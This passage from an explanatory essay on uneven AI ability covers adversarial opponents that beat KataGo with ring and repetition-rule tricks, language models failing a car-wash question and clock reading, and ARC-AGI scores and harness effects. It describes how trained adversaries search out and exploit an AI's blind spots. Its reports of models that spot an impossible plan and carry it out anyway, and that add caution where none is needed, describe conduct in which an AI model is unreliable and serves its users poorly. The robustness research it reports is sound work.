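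The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back. Go has a rule against repeating an earlier board position, and here it forbids the recapture. A group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives, and KataGo loses the game. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network's input even marks the forbidden moves.

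The transformer result is important because it rules out convolution as the cause, so switching to a design without convolution doesn't solve the problem. At 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

KataGo has since adopted transformers, with official support beginning in version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026. Its training site describes the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. It isn't clear how well they resist the ring attack. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues beat had only 563 GPU-days of training and no special practice with rings, so its failure is weak evidence about the new models.

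### Why more training has not closed the gap

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer attributes the problem to self-play, in which two copies of the same program rarely build rings against each other, so the network trains on few of them. It trains on a huge number of ordinary fights in which large groups race to capture one another, but it applies what it learns from those fights to rings less than a human player would.

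A few hundred examples of rings would not be enough either, because rings vary so much. A ring can be large or small and tightly or loosely connected. The stones inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and the ring may or may not have secure space of its own. Each combination can require different moves. According to the developer, an adversary finds one or two combinations that work and has no incentive to find others. Training KataGo on those does not teach it to handle the rest.

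This fits what happened in the nine-round experiment. The successive adversaries all used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human would find these differences subtle and the new rings no harder to handle. KataGo learned to beat each version it had met, but new versions still beat it. However, the explanation has not been tested directly. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, but for a slightly different reason. A program that only plays opponents like itself may settle on a way of judging groups that its games never test.

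The gift attack seems to have almost the opposite cause. The developer says that the rule against repetition makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and that the shape the adversary builds is usually harmless. When he changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess is that the network learned a pattern that nearly always holds and applies it too widely. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the mistake about the ring.

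Go programs had blind spots before these. Wang mentions the ladder, a simple zigzag chase that beginners learn early, and a complicated opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger. Programmers dealt with both through targeted fixes, which did nothing to prevent the ring. It is reasonable to expect a fix for rings in time too, especially since attacks on defended versions take more resources than the first one did.

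### Opponents who search and people who adapt

Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the ring before they did. A mistake that takes a million practice games to find hardly counts against the program for a player who uses it to study, because the positions almost never come up.

That argument is weak when applied to a contest, because a rival who wants to win has a reason to run the search, and only one person has to run it. After the adversary had found the ring, Pelrine needed only its game records. Other people have since used the method against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a closed program owned by Tencent.

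Access does matter, though. Wang and colleagues had a fixed copy of KataGo that they could query as often as they liked. Their adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are remarkably high for a player of beginner's strength, but too low to win a match. A program would be harder to attack if its owner kept it private and changed it often, at least until a person worked out the general idea behind the attack. These results don't show whether opponents could exploit a more general system in the same way.

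Another objection is that people have blind spots too. Some professionals lose repeatedly to a particular style of play. Nobody can freeze a copy of Shin Jin-seo and train an opponent against it for a million games, so nobody knows how well he would do against such an opponent, and he might do badly.

Tseng and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a standard they call human robustness. A program can have weaknesses and still meet the standard, as long as no opponent can make it commit game-losing blunders that a human would not commit. KataGo fails because the moves that would save it are simple. A person can explain the danger to a novice in a few minutes, and the novice will then usually avoid it.

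The other difference is that Shin could adapt after a loss. He lost his first game against KataGo on 17 July 2026. Two days later, when KataGo opened in the same corner, he answered differently and steered the game into a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes this as a way of leaving KataGo fewer variations to choose from later. The program on KGS, by contrast, lost to Pelrine's ring repeatedly. Its network was fixed, so it could not learn from its losses.

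KataGo improves between versions, but its developer has to notice the problem, add training positions and retrain the network. He did this in December 2022 and again in February 2024, when he added examples of the newer ring and of the gift attack. By May 2024, Tseng and colleagues had a network trained on both sets of positions, but they still trained an adversary that won most of its games against it.

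In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to stop them, which is somewhat encouraging for the defender. Because defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, a program that kept learning while its opponent was still experimenting might stay ahead. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind but did not test one.

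## Easy questions that strong language models get wrong

Finding KataGo's weakness took a specially trained opponent and a huge number of practice games. People find weaknesses in language models with far less effort, sometimes by typing in an everyday question. Two examples that attracted attention in 2026 were a question about washing a car and the task of reading analog clocks.

### Walk or drive

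In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chat assistants (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. All four recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), even though he needed the car there to wash it.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 42 of the 53 wrongly chose walking. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models were right every time, 33 were wrong every time, and about 20% of the 530 answers were right. The five included Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model, while the newer and more powerful Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times out of ten.

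Most of the wrong answers gave sensible reasons for not driving a short distance, such as saving fuel. Some chose walking even after mentioning why the car was needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go into an automatic wash. Perplexity's Sonar correctly chose driving in the single run, but for a bad reason. It argued that walking burns calories and that producing the extra food pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten further runs, it made the same argument but chose walking every time.

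Some newer models get this exact question right. Opper, the software company behind the test, also runs public polls in which models answer questions. GPT-5.4 chose driving in *I have a car I need to wash*, and Claude Opus 4.8 chose it in *I want to wash my car*. But each of these is a single answer, and in Opper's poll of 35 models, *I Want to Wash My Car*, 22 chose walking and 12 chose driving.

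### How much the distance counts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how strongly the distance affects the answer. They used seven models with public weights, which let them read off the probability of each answer directly. After a question about a car wash 100 metres away, they added the word "Final:" and compared the two possible next words:

*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive).

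A positive score means that the model favours walking. Six of the seven models had positive scores on all six phrasings of the question.

Li and colleagues then changed either the distance or the goal and measured how much the score changed. In one version, the car wash was 100 kilometres away instead of 100 metres. In another, the user wanted to buy a coffee instead of getting the car washed. For the six models that favoured walking, changing the distance shifted the score 8.7 to 38 times as much as changing the goal did.

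This ratio depends heavily on the replacement text, and making the distance a thousand times longer is a drastic edit. When Li and colleagues used vaguer phrases, such as "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio for the same six models was between 1.2 and 19. They therefore treat the ratio only as a rough sign that the distance matters more than the goal.

Stronger evidence comes from varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in both the car-wash question and a question about fetching coffee. For coffee, it makes sense to walk to a nearby shop and drive to a distant one. For the car wash, the score should be negative, which favours driving, at every distance. Instead, the car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee scores in all seven models, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. The goal of washing the car only shifted the scores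 towards driving by a roughly constant amount.

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored walking at +8.4 for a coffee shop 10 metres away and +4.9 for a car wash at the same distance. The lower score still means odds of about 134 to 1 in favour of walking. The model favoured walking to the car wash even at one kilometre and switched to driving only at two.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that favoured driving to the car wash at 100 metres, but its scores followed the same pattern. It had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift made it choose driving. In Wunderlich's test, the model was right only once in ten runs.

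### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that leans towards driving in general will get the car-wash question right without considering that the car has to be there. To detect this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. A good adviser should change its answer after the edit. Li and colleagues define selectivity as the share of answers that respect the requirement when it applies, minus the share that give the same answer when it doesn't. A model that always gives the cautious answer scores zero.

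| | Cautious answer when needed | Cautious answer when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

These results are from July 2026. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the same raters largely agreed. The table shows why a score on trick questions alone can mislead. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, but it often acted on requirements that didn't, so it ranks first of the ten models tested on trick questions alone and fourth when both kinds of question count.

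Questions like the original one, where an object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. When that requirement applied, the ten models got 73% of them right, compared with at least 92% for every other type. GPT-5.4 got 47% right, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of them right.

### Reading a clock

Models also struggle with some easy tasks that have no hidden requirement, such as reading a clock. On ClockBench, the best model read analog clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Agarwal (2026), in *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time*, identifies the model as GPT-5.4 High and gives its score as 50.6%. Agarwal also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came last, even though it was one of the five models that never failed the car-wash question.

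Scores on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks, have risen quickly. The best score was 13.3% when The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported on the test, and it had reached 39.4% on the leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. Models released since GPT-5.4 may well do better.

ClockBench tests whether a model can tell if a clock shows a possible time, read that time, and work out the new time after adding some hours, turning a hand or moving to another time zone. Models seem to struggle mostly with seeing where the hands point. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* found that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the label, but that accuracy collapsed when the tip stopped short. The hour hand on most clocks stops well inside the ring of numbers, so the model has to extend the line and often gets the direction wrong. The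 same problem would affect reading speedometers and pressure gauges.

Extra reasoning does not necessarily help models read clocks. On the ClockBench leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 High, a setting that reasons for longer, scored 11.1%. The "Thinking" version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 14.4%, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version. If a model has misread the picture, it can easily reason about it in words at length and still get the time wrong.

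### Rewards and training data

In his review of 2025, Karpathy attributed jaggedness largely to a newer stage of training in which models attempt problems and are rewarded when a program confirms the answer. This training works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can check millions of attempts, so ability rises sharply in those areas and much less elsewhere.

The explanation fits the general pattern, but it only partly accounts for the AI Index's contrast between a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad and poor results on reading clocks. Clock reading is also easy to check, since a program could draw any number of clocks and record the time on each. Checkable answers can't be enough, then, and developers also have to decide that a skill is worth training. The explanation fits the car-wash question better, because somebody has to think of each hidden requirement before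 a computer can reward a model for taking it into account.

*Cognitive Dark Matter* argues more broadly that models are unreliable wherever their training data is thin, and that the data mostly records what people did and wrote, with little of the thinking behind it. People rarely write down that a car has to be present to be washed, because everyone knows it. The paper also finds that tests published with three leading models rarely cover the abilities it considers missing. This helps explain why developers overlook the gaps, but it does not show that thin data caused them.

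Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because models often state the relevant fact when someone asks for it directly. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 questions that each hide an impossible plan, such as refuelling a battery-powered car at a petrol station, among irrelevant numbers. When a model noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway, the researchers asked again without the distracting task, and the model could often supply the missing common sense. Since the model had already noticed the problem, this is less surprising than it sounds, and it is weaker evidence about cases where a model never mentioned the problem.

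Models averaged 40% on the *BrainBench* (2026) questions that had an unstated physical requirement. The paper similarly attributes these errors to a habit that usually gives the right answer. For example, walking is normally good advice when a destination is close.

### A puzzle solver that fails the easiest puzzles

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how training data can produce such a habit. Bhatia trained a small language model to solve the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Its only training data was a million solutions that a conventional algorithm had produced from random starting boards. Each solution was written as the starting board followed by a list of moves.

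The model learned to solve 99.9% of random boards. It chose the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996 of 3,000 test boards. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. When he gave it a board already solved, it failed in the same way instead of stopping. It assigned its first mistakes a probability of more than 97%, so its confidence didn't indicate that they were wrong.

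Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million starting boards probably contained none that easy. The model had seen many nearly solved boards, but only at the end of long solutions. A person who can solve hard boards can also solve easy ones, because people usually learn the easy ones first.

The cause is clear here because Bhatia chose all the training data, and the natural remedy would be to add more easy boards. Nobody has such a complete view of a commercial language model's training data, and a wrong answer to the car-wash question can't be exactly the same kind of failure if the model already has the knowledge it needs.

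### Missing self-monitoring

People also avoid absurd mistakes by checking their work. *Cognitive Dark Matter* describes asking models for a web application with three chess positions in which the player can checkmate in one move. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could write the hundreds of lines of code needed to display a board, but the positions were often illegal. A chess library that the program already used could have caught the errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had access to feedback but still repeated the same approach after several failures. The test was informal, and the paper says newer models may pass it.

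It also looks at how success declines on longer tasks. If a system were equally likely to fail at every moment and could never recover, the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be about 0.3 times as long as those it completed half the time. The actual ratio is about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos and 0.04 for people, so people's success falls off more gradually as tasks get longer. Either noticing and repairing mistakes or learning during the task would produce this pattern.

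Self-monitoring helps only if a model acts on what it notices. Wu and colleagues found many answers in which the model pointed out the impossible premise and then carried on with the plan, much as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with the car wash.

### A step learned only approximately

A model may also get easy questions wrong because it has learned an intermediate step well enough for most cases but not exactly. This is hard to check in a large model because nobody knows all the steps it should perform. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a small task in which every step is known.

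In this task, a network receives a series of boards. Each board has four records, and each record puts a weight into one of five slots. The first layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The second layer uses only the total in slot 1, which counts as low at 12 or less, high at 24 or more, and neutral in between. A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high total turns it on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged.

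The network has to predict the category of the next board. When the switch is off, the probabilities of low, neutral and high are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When it is on, they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A good predictor therefore needs the total in slot 1 and a memory of the switch.

Tsiokos trained small networks on this prediction alone. He then tested whether probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a network's internal state, could read the totals. They could read the slot-1 total on 97–98% of boards, but the totals for the other four slots on only 5–10%, down from an average of about 30% before training. In another version of the task that needed all five slots, probes could read all five totals on 88–95% of boards. This fits Karpathy's view that training builds the abilities its rewards depend on.

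The networks' average error was tiny, but they failed badly on some unusual sequences. Tsiokos tested them on a high or low board followed by up to eight neutral ones. The largest error, measured as half the sum of the differences between the predicted and correct probabilities, was about 0.25. A network that had the switch in the wrong position would make an error of exactly this size:

½ × (|1/2 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/2|) = 1/4.

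Eight neutral boards in a row occur only about once in 65,000 tries, so these failures barely affect the average. In a later study, Tsiokos added such sequences to the training, and the errors were smaller, but none of the nine runs passed all his tests.

Networks also put some boards in the wrong category. In three runs, 433 of the 473 misread boards had slot-1 totals at or next to a cutoff, where a small mistake in the total changes the category.

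Tsiokos also trained networks to report the totals along with the prediction, but this did not fix the problem. These networks got all five totals right on 79–84% of boards but misread 473 to 815 boards per run, compared with 58 to 328 for networks trained on the prediction alone. The reported totals did not feed into the prediction, so he next tried connecting them, and then supplying exact totals.

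| What the prediction could use | Misread boards in three runs | Runs that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Records only, with learned totals unconnected | 331, 725, 637 | 0 of 3 |
| Records and learned totals | 117, 43, 39 | 0 of 3 |
| Records and exact totals, with a separate input for each value | 0, 0, 2 | 1 of 3 |
| Records and exact totals, as ordinary numbers | 317, 121, 10 | 0 of 3 |

Connecting the learned totals cut misread boards by a factor of 2.8 to 17. Using exact totals nearly eliminated them, but only in one of the two formats. Even then, two of the three runs failed at least one test of the predictions, and Tsiokos has not identified why.

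Tsiokos also took a network that computed all five totals perfectly and trained it further on the prediction alone. After a single training step, it got all five right on only 2 to 13 of 128 test boards. Continuing to train it on the totals as well prevented most of this drop in accuracy.

These networks have only about 40,000 parameters, and Tsiokos leaves open whether the results apply to larger systems. But the results show that a network can contain useful information without using it properly, which is one possible explanation for the car-wash failures. They also show that training a network to do better on an intermediate step may help little if its final answer does not depend on that step.

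### Trick questions and second looks

Some people object that the car-wash question is a trick that people would fall for too, and many do. When Wunderlich arranged for 10,000 people to answer it, only 71.5% correctly chose driving. GPT-5 did about as well, with seven right answers in ten. Seven models did better, which puts them ahead of the average person on this question.

However, the people only had to choose between two buttons and had little reason to think hard. Someone who answered wrong in a hurry would probably notice the mistake once at the car wash, whereas 33 models were wrong on every run. The baseline for the worst case is a competent person, so mistakes people make through inattention don't excuse the models' failures. The objection also doesn't apply to clocks, which aren't tricky.

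A fairer objection is that researchers select questions that models get wrong. Wu and colleagues kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote those it found too easy. The best of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. The figures are more relevant to a contest, because an opponent would also choose questions that the model tends to fail.

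A second look or a better prompt fixes some failures. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* describes an interview-coaching system that answered "drive" when every model its developers tried without the system answered "walk". The system added a role, a reasoning framework and background information to the user's question. Wu and colleagues also report that simple prompts closed much of the gap on their questions.

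But all of their questions contain a trap, so a prompt that makes a model more suspicious of everything would raise its score. Li and colleagues used their paired questions to check for this. They tried three prompts on four models, including one that asked the model to list the conditions for success first. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent object or place was missing. It made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious answer 31 percentage points more often when it was unnecessary.

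A tool such as a chess library can reject an illegal position, but only if the model or its user runs the check. Bhatia's model had near-total confidence in its wrong moves, so a rule to seek help only when confidence was low would not have caught them.

### Patches and recurring failures

A model can start answering a well-known question correctly just because the question has been publicized. In one of Opper's later polls, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, which searches the web, chose driving and cited the published car-wash test in its explanation. In another Opper poll, which gave the distance as 50 yards instead of 50 metres, it chose walking. These are single answers from a model that had been inconsistent before, but they show that a correct answer to the original question may prove little.

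GPT-5.4 correctly chose driving in Opper's poll, but Li and colleagues found that it was right on only 47% of new questions in which something had to be at the destination. It still often made the mistake that made the original question famous when that mistake could take other forms. KataGo similarly learned to beat known ring-shaped attacks and then lost to new ones.

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to have improved more generally. It answered correctly in all ten of Wunderlich's runs and on all of Li and colleagues' new questions of this type, which is hard to explain by memorisation of one viral question. But in 18% of cases it still acted on requirements that did not apply, and it avoided only 44.5% of the traps that Wu and colleagues selected for their difficulty.

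## The ARC-AGI puzzles and whether the gaps close

The best record of how long failures like these last is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs it. The designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version. AI systems did badly on each of the three versions when it came out but have since scored highly on all three.

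### A puzzle from each version

An ARC-AGI-1 task gives the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) mentions a rule that removes everything except the largest structure. Someone who sees two or three cluttered grids, each next to a copy containing only its biggest shape, will probably work out the rule quickly. Every task has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old tasks doesn't help.

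ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several steps in each task. A task might include a key that gives a colour for each number of holes in a shape. The solver has to recognise the key as a key, count the holes in each grey shape and fill in the matching colour. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-2 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

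ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026 and replaced the static puzzles with 135 small video games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. One game, labelled tu93, resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player sees only coloured cells on a 64-by-64 grid and has to try actions to discover what moves, what is dangerous and what ends the level. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The first level of each game serves as an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

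### What the human baselines mean

Each version has a different human baseline, and none of them measures the best human performance. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks for ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 people in person and required that at least two people solve each task within two attempts. These testers averaged about 60%, though they were not a representative sample.

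For ARC-AGI-3, about ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard and doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players beat one game, nine of 13 beat tu93, and only two of 12 beat sp80. The private games, which determine the official scores, are harder. Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans "reliably score >90%", but these results don't support that.

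ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on the number of actions. If the median person who finished a level needed *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score for the level is

(*h*/*a*)².

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The score for a level can't go above 115%, unfinished levels count as zero, and later levels have more weight. A model that finished every level of every game with three times the median number of actions would therefore score 11%. A very low score can mean either that a model is very bad at the games or that it solves them inefficiently.

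The median counts only people who finished the level, so a full score is harder to reach than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Few people could match the median finisher on every level of every game, though the best player on any one game would do better than its median finisher.

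### Chollet's argument

ARC Prize explains that in 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills on unknown tasks. On this definition, being very good at Go is weak evidence of intelligence, because a program can get there through tens of millions of practice games. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. If untrained people can work out a new kind of puzzle and an AI system can't, the system lacks part of general intelligence, whatever else it can do. ARC Prize concludes that as long as such a gap remains, "we do not have AGI".

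Under this definition, a single kind of task that people can learn and an AI system can't is enough to refute a claim of AGI, but no score on a limited set of puzzles could prove one. Such a gap also has little bearing on whether the system is superhuman in effect. A system that fails at puzzles about coloured grids might still design weapons or run a company better than any group of people.

*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and calls the term "jagged intelligence" imprecise for language models. It argues that models that reason step by step are reliable only where their training data covers the subject and a program can check the answers, while human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the subject. That contrast seems too sharp, since people also reason better about things they know. But if the account is broadly right, the gaps lie wherever developers have not yet trained their models, and developers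 have to close them one at a time.

### Scores since 2020

| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
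| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The December 2025 score comes from ARC Prize's review of that year, and the two scores for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize revised its scoring soon after ARC-AGI-3 launched. The best launch score was originally 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

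The same model could score very high on one version of ARC-AGI and very low on the next. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the average person, but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Someone who knew only its ARC-AGI-2 score would have badly misjudged how it would do on ARC-AGI-3.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has two official results on ARC-AGI-3, both from September 2026. It scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts. The model and the hidden games were the same in both cases. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still gave these two figures on 28 October.

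The foundation's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. With it, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the game record when it gets too long.

In the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from only a list of past moves and brief notes. The setup also dropped the oldest moves once the list grew too long. OpenAI showed in July that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much text. So part of the gap that ARC-AGI-3 revealed at its launch may have come from the testing software.

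Memory mattered more than reasoning effort for Astra. With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7%, far higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. That is still about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved.

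A harness can also supply a strategy that the model would otherwise have to find itself. In early tests, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game that it had failed completely without the harness. The strategy they had supplied didn't carry over to another game, where the model scored zero with or without the harness. Chollet therefore rules out harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

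The Provider Adapter appears to pass that test, so 99.9% is a legitimate result for Astra as a whole system. It is also the better number to compare with people's results, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. 62.7% is the right number for comparing one company's model with another's. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The Standard result also shows a real weakness, because Astra did much worse when it had to decide for itself what to write down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to handle that decision.

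Anyone worried about what an AI system could do in the world should judge the whole system, because its owner will give it the best memory and tools available. By that standard, Astra was very good at these games. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This doesn't quite make it superhuman at the task, because the best humans also beat the median finisher by some margin.

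### The case that gaps are temporary

The dates support the view that jaggedness is a passing phase. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for models for about five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3.0% to 92.5% in 14 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 took less than six months to rise from 0.50% to either of Astra's results. When GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%, Alberto extended the trend and expected models to saturate the test by the end of 2026. With the Provider Adapter, that happened within a few months.

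How Astra played is further evidence. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand and planned its moves from them. A model can't pass by memorising the public games, because the hidden ones are deliberately different. ARC Prize, which designed the games, had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it learned to finish them. Instead, it found that once the best models understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people do, so this gap closed along with the others.

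### Training towards the test

Sceptics reply that a model can score highly on a benchmark and still lack the ability it is meant to test. Developers have strong reasons to aim at ARC-AGI. Five AI labs sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, and OpenAI used the foundation's praise in its launch of Astra. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands or millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After enough of this training, the hidden puzzles no longer require much adaptation.

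The paper *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched the grid's numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had seen a good deal of ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that material.

A clearer example is a much smaller model that Cognizant trained only on ARC puzzles and that can do nothing else. It has 75 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. After about four hours of training and testing on a single processor, it had solved 76% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-1, a test of general intelligence, compared with the online workers' average of 64%. It solved about 17% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format.

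Some of the gains in large models may be this narrow, even though the models themselves are not. Claude Opus 5 came out after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public and did far better on it than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, according to The Decoder. It worked out one familiar kind of game before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on another game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, though his results can't show what Anthropic trained on.

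Astra also didn't improve at everything. TNW reports that at launch it scored 61 on a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. It did worse than that model on some tasks, including banking support and reasoning over long documents. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ARC-AGI-3 measured the main ability AI still lacked.

But sceptics can take this too far, because people also close many of their gaps by training on a type of task, and a skill that came from targeted training still works. The doubt is whether the skill carries over to tasks that nobody trained for. The successive versions of ARC-AGI suggest a partial answer. Models that did well on one version failed the next when it was new, so their skill had not carried over far enough.

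### What the designers leave out

A low score at launch is weak evidence of how common gaps are. Suppose there are 1,000 new puzzles that people can solve, and an AI system fails 50 of them. If a designer keeps only those 50, the system will score zero on the published test. It would also score zero if it had failed 500 and the designer had kept those. If a better system later fails only five in 1,000, the designer can go through more puzzles and publish another test on which AI scores zero, so launch scores can stay near zero for years while gaps become rarer.

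Wu and colleagues selected their trick questions in roughly this way, but selection in the ARC series is less direct. ARC-AGI-3 included a game only if people could solve it and random play almost never would. The paper mentions no rule against games that leading models could solve, though the designers chose the format with the weaknesses of current models in mind. They found a real weakness in learning unfamiliar games, but their scores can't show how large a part of human ability such learning is.

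ARC-AGI-2 excluded any puzzle that fewer than two people could solve, even if an AI system would have found it simple. ARC Prize says this selection left it with a collection of very difficult tasks, which it might use for a harder test one day. The published scores don't show whether models do better than people on those tasks. The test can therefore show many ways in which AI falls short of people, but almost none in which it is ahead. Even on ARC-AGI-3, where a system can earn a little extra for efficiency on a level, the total score is capped at 100%.

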